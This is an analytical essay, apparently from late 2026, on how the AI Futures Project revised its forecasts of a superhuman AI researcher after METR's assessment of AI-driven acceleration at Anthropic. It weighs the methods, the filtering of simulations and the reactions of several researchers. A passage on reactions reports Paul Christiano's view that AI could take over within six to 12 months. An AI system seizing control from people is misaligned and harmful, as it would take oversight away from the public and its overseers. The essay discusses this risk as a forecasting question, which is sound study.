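| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | Little change; new ways of estimating the coding milestone |
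| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

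A simple calculation suggests that the faster trend brought Kokotajlo's date forward by about 18 months and the lower requirement by about six. The best measured 80% horizon was then about 1.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.5 months, reaching three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 66 months. At one every four months, it takes 48. Lowering the requirement to one year of work cuts this to 42 months. Counting from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, that gives the summer of 2029. Kokotajlo's actual median was a year earlier, presumably because his model also lets the trend steepen and AI speed up the research.

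The lower requirement is harder to defend than the faster doubling time. The doubling time came from new measurements, but nobody has measured what time horizon an AI needs before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo lowered that number because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and the same model had already moved his date through its effect on the measured trend. Counting it twice may well be justified, since a model's usefulness is different from its score, but a forecaster's enthusiasm can influence this number more easily than any other part of the calculation.

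By August, the group itself saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It was unclear what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend should steepen, and different answers led to vastly different dates. A year earlier, titotal had raised much the same problem.

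Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to estimate when coding would be automated. One used AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtracted 1 and extrapolated the growth of the remainder. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year, 5 after 18 months and 9 after two years.

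This method is closer to what the forecast is about than a benchmark is, but both require someone to choose the threshold for an automated coder. In this example, raising the required uplift from 9 to 33 adds another year. The method also needs a good estimate of today's uplift, and engineers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

The new methods barely changed the group's dates but made the authors "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR published a result that had less than a 4% chance under the group's most aggressive forecast.

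### Grading *AI 2027*

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues also compared events with their scenario and estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, AI automates coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would take 35 months and happen in March 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median at the time.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores, data-centre construction and similar measures, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. By the group's own estimate, the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Revenue was at 80% of its predicted level, and one of the scenario's authors replied that it had since risen above the prediction.

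Uplift matters most of these, because the scenario's later events, and their fast pace, all follow from AI speeding up research. If uplift really was at 17% of its predicted level, benchmarks and data centres could have stayed on schedule for years without producing an intelligence explosion.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven acceleration METR had found at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. If events had continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, they would have been about seven months behind it by then. The two figures measure different things, since the 65% pace averages many predictions and the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up progress. But within a year, the group's estimate of AI's help with research went from far below the scenario to ahead of it. Either that help grew extremely fast or at least one of the estimates was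 badly wrong.

### The update of 10 November 2026

Lifland and colleagues published their update five days after METR's assessment. From METR's figures for Anthropic, they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date | Relies on METR's estimate? | Includes further speed-up from automation? |
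|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | In part | No |
| Extend staff's reports of labour uplift | mid-2028 | No | No |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 | No | No |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 | In part | No |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Entirely | Yes |

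The first method assumes that research taste is the last thing AI needs to replace human researchers, and that AI's taste will keep improving at its recent rate. It gives a date of July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its other inputs. But nobody has a good test of taste, and the evaluations that models designed for METR were poor, which doesn't suggest that the models are a few months from matching the best researchers.

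Extrapolating from staff's reports of labour uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. According to the paper, this could be too late because the assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious, or too early because staff may be exaggerating how much AI helps them.

Extending the levels of automation relies on Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which could stall after its rapid rise if the remaining tasks are harder.

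The fourth method uses the ECI. Lifland and colleagues argue that each extra ECI point must recently have added more uplift than the last, and they extend that increase in a straight line. If staff report their uplift accurately, this gives December 2027. If AI contributed almost nothing a year ago and all the speed-up has come since, it gives July. The second date is earlier because the same speed-up would have taken less time to appear.

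They also used a toy model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. In that case, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive some time in 2027. This result is not much use for deciding whether AGI is near, because it assumes that software alone is enough, which is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

### Filtering the old model

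The February 2027 date comes from the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations, each with its own values for uncertain quantities such as how hard coding is to automate. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026 and looked at when those produced a superhuman AI researcher. They also tried requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, which gave a later date because it removed many of the fastest-growing simulations.

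Filtering is a standard way to learn from evidence, and it works well if the model is a good description of how that evidence could have come about. But it is risky when the evidence was very unlikely under the model. In Kokotajlo's forecast, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would have had such a large speed-up by November. Those that did are unusual, but only in ways that the model includes.

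In a typical simulation that survives the filter, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matches that of a median researcher. This is how the model produces a 1.7-fold speed-up, and it leads to a very early date. OpenAI's researchers still complain that their agents lack taste, although Anthropic's models may be better. If the speed-up comes from coding help or extra experiments instead, the filtered model overestimates AI's taste and its date is too early.

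The forecasters considered several explanations for the model's failure to predict METR's result, but reached no firm conclusion. They didn't simply adopt the February date. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

### How much depends on METR

The two methods that do not use METR's estimate give late 2027 and mid-2028. They could still support early dates if METR had never visited Anthropic, though not one as early as February. The update is therefore better supported than if it came from one number.

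However, the five methods are not fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the staff reports, the automation levels and most of the data behind METR's assessment. If the company was catching up with its rivals in late 2025, or if its staff and AI judges overrate what AI does, several methods will be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between five separate sources. None of the methods uses evidence from OpenAI, whose own index shows only a small acceleration.

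The conclusion also depends on how much of METR's range one takes seriously. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, which would have been far less surprising under the old model. Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute would also lower the estimate of AI's contribution. If the pace were 1.9 times the old one and AI caused less than half of the acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of less than 1.45.

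Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the 1.7 estimate of AI's contribution is about right, and a 20% chance if the true contribution is much smaller. A forecaster who is 60% confident in the 1.7 should then give an overall probability of 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 20% = 53%, while one who is 40% confident should give 42%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how two people who disagree only about one redacted report could land on opposite sides of 50%.

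### Reactions to the update

Zvi puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project much less than someone reading the headlines would think.

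He is more critical of how people reached their new forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, so he thinks the METR report should have changed forecasts only slightly. If he is right, the November jump was partly a delayed reaction to older news. But there is good reason to trust METR more than the companies, which benefit when people believe their models are improving quickly.

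Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, gave one of the most alarming responses. Mother Jones quotes him, speaking personally, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and could take over in six to 12 months. He is one of the most respected people in the field, but he gave no percentage, so it will be hard to say whether he was right. A "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 30%, and either would be consistent with no disaster happening.

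Cotra has said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively" she means extending a trend, which isn't the same as making a forecast. She also wants far more and better evidence. Mother Jones points out that she and Christiano are married, and that the people who worry most about AI takeover are a small group. Their forecasts should not count as many separate opinions. The magazine reports that even within this group, the usual view is that extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

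Ryan Greenblatt's most recent estimate predates METR's assessment. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had found that AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, when he had expected it to be only four times as long. The horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies was shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of only two or three, and that gap didn't seem to be growing quickly. The gap for ordinary tasks is much smaller than the 33-fold gap that Naam estimates, and closer to what remains after correcting for differences between the tasks.

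Greenblatt's speed-up forecast for 2026 was well below METR's estimate, so his probability has presumably risen since April. But he and the AI Futures Project may be predicting slightly different things, since a company might prefer its AI researchers to the best human ones before AI can do every part of the research.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress exploding once it does. The reactions often combine these two questions. He argues that a doubled pace rules out the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. Bottlenecks could still appear later, which he had always considered the more plausible version of the bottleneck argument. He also leaves open whether software progress depends on ever larger training runs.

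He adds that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration can't dismiss it. If AI added little labour, Anthropic's research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which also strengthens the feedback. This is a good argument against someone who accepts the faster pace and thinks nothing else changed. It works less well against Tadepalli, who says Anthropic did increase its effort, by using more chips for experiments.

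The sceptics mostly dispute the feedback rather than the speed-up. Naam thinks the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself and the task lengths behind these forecasts are far too long. He expects very rapid progress without a sudden explosion, but concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next". Gary Marcus had dismissed the original scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. Neither has given a probability for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so their forecasts will be as hard to score as Christiano's.

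### What the changing dates say about reliability

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later once and earlier three times, usually by a year or more. A lot of new evidence appeared during these 19 months, and a forecaster who never changed their mind would have been ignoring it. The revisions are therefore weak support for critics' view that the forecasts are worthless.

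A change in the median also looks larger than the change in belief behind it. If a forecaster puts about a 12% probability on AGI arriving in each year near the median, a one-year shift in the median means a change of only about 12 percentage points in their probability of AGI by any nearby date.

There is a mathematical limit on how much a good forecaster's probability should move. Take a question that will eventually have a yes-or-no answer, and square each change in the probability, including the last jump to 0% or 100%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these squares add up on average to

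p × (1 − p)

where p is the starting probability. Someone who starts at 50% has an average total of 0.25. Suppose their probability of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 goes from 50% to 35%, then 55%, then 75%. The squares of these three changes add up to about 0.10, well within the limit. But six or seven swings of 20 points would use up the whole 0.25 before anyone knew the answer. If the group's quarterly updates keep moving that much in both directions through 2027 and into 2028, it will be fair to conclude that the authors overreact to news. The changes so far are too few to say so.

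The reasons for the changes are more worrying than their size. The December 2025 revision delayed the model's date by three to five years, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. METR's assessment then suggested that AI was already helping much more than the new model allowed. So one assumption, which nobody could measure well at the time, moved the date by years and then helped to move it back within 11 months.

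A range of dates should be wide enough to allow for that kind of mistake. The AI Futures Model's ranges evidently weren't, since METR's result was so unlikely under them. The new forecasts rest on a similar assumption, that METR has correctly identified how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. If a later assessment halves AI's share, the forecast dates will probably be a year or more later.

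The model is still useful for showing how a forecast depends on its assumptions. A forecaster who believes METR's estimate, and expects AI's research taste to keep improving as it has, can't easily avoid a date in 2027 or 2028. The model is much less useful for judging whether those assumptions are right. Its most extreme result, from the filtered model, is an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of February 2027, so events will soon test it.
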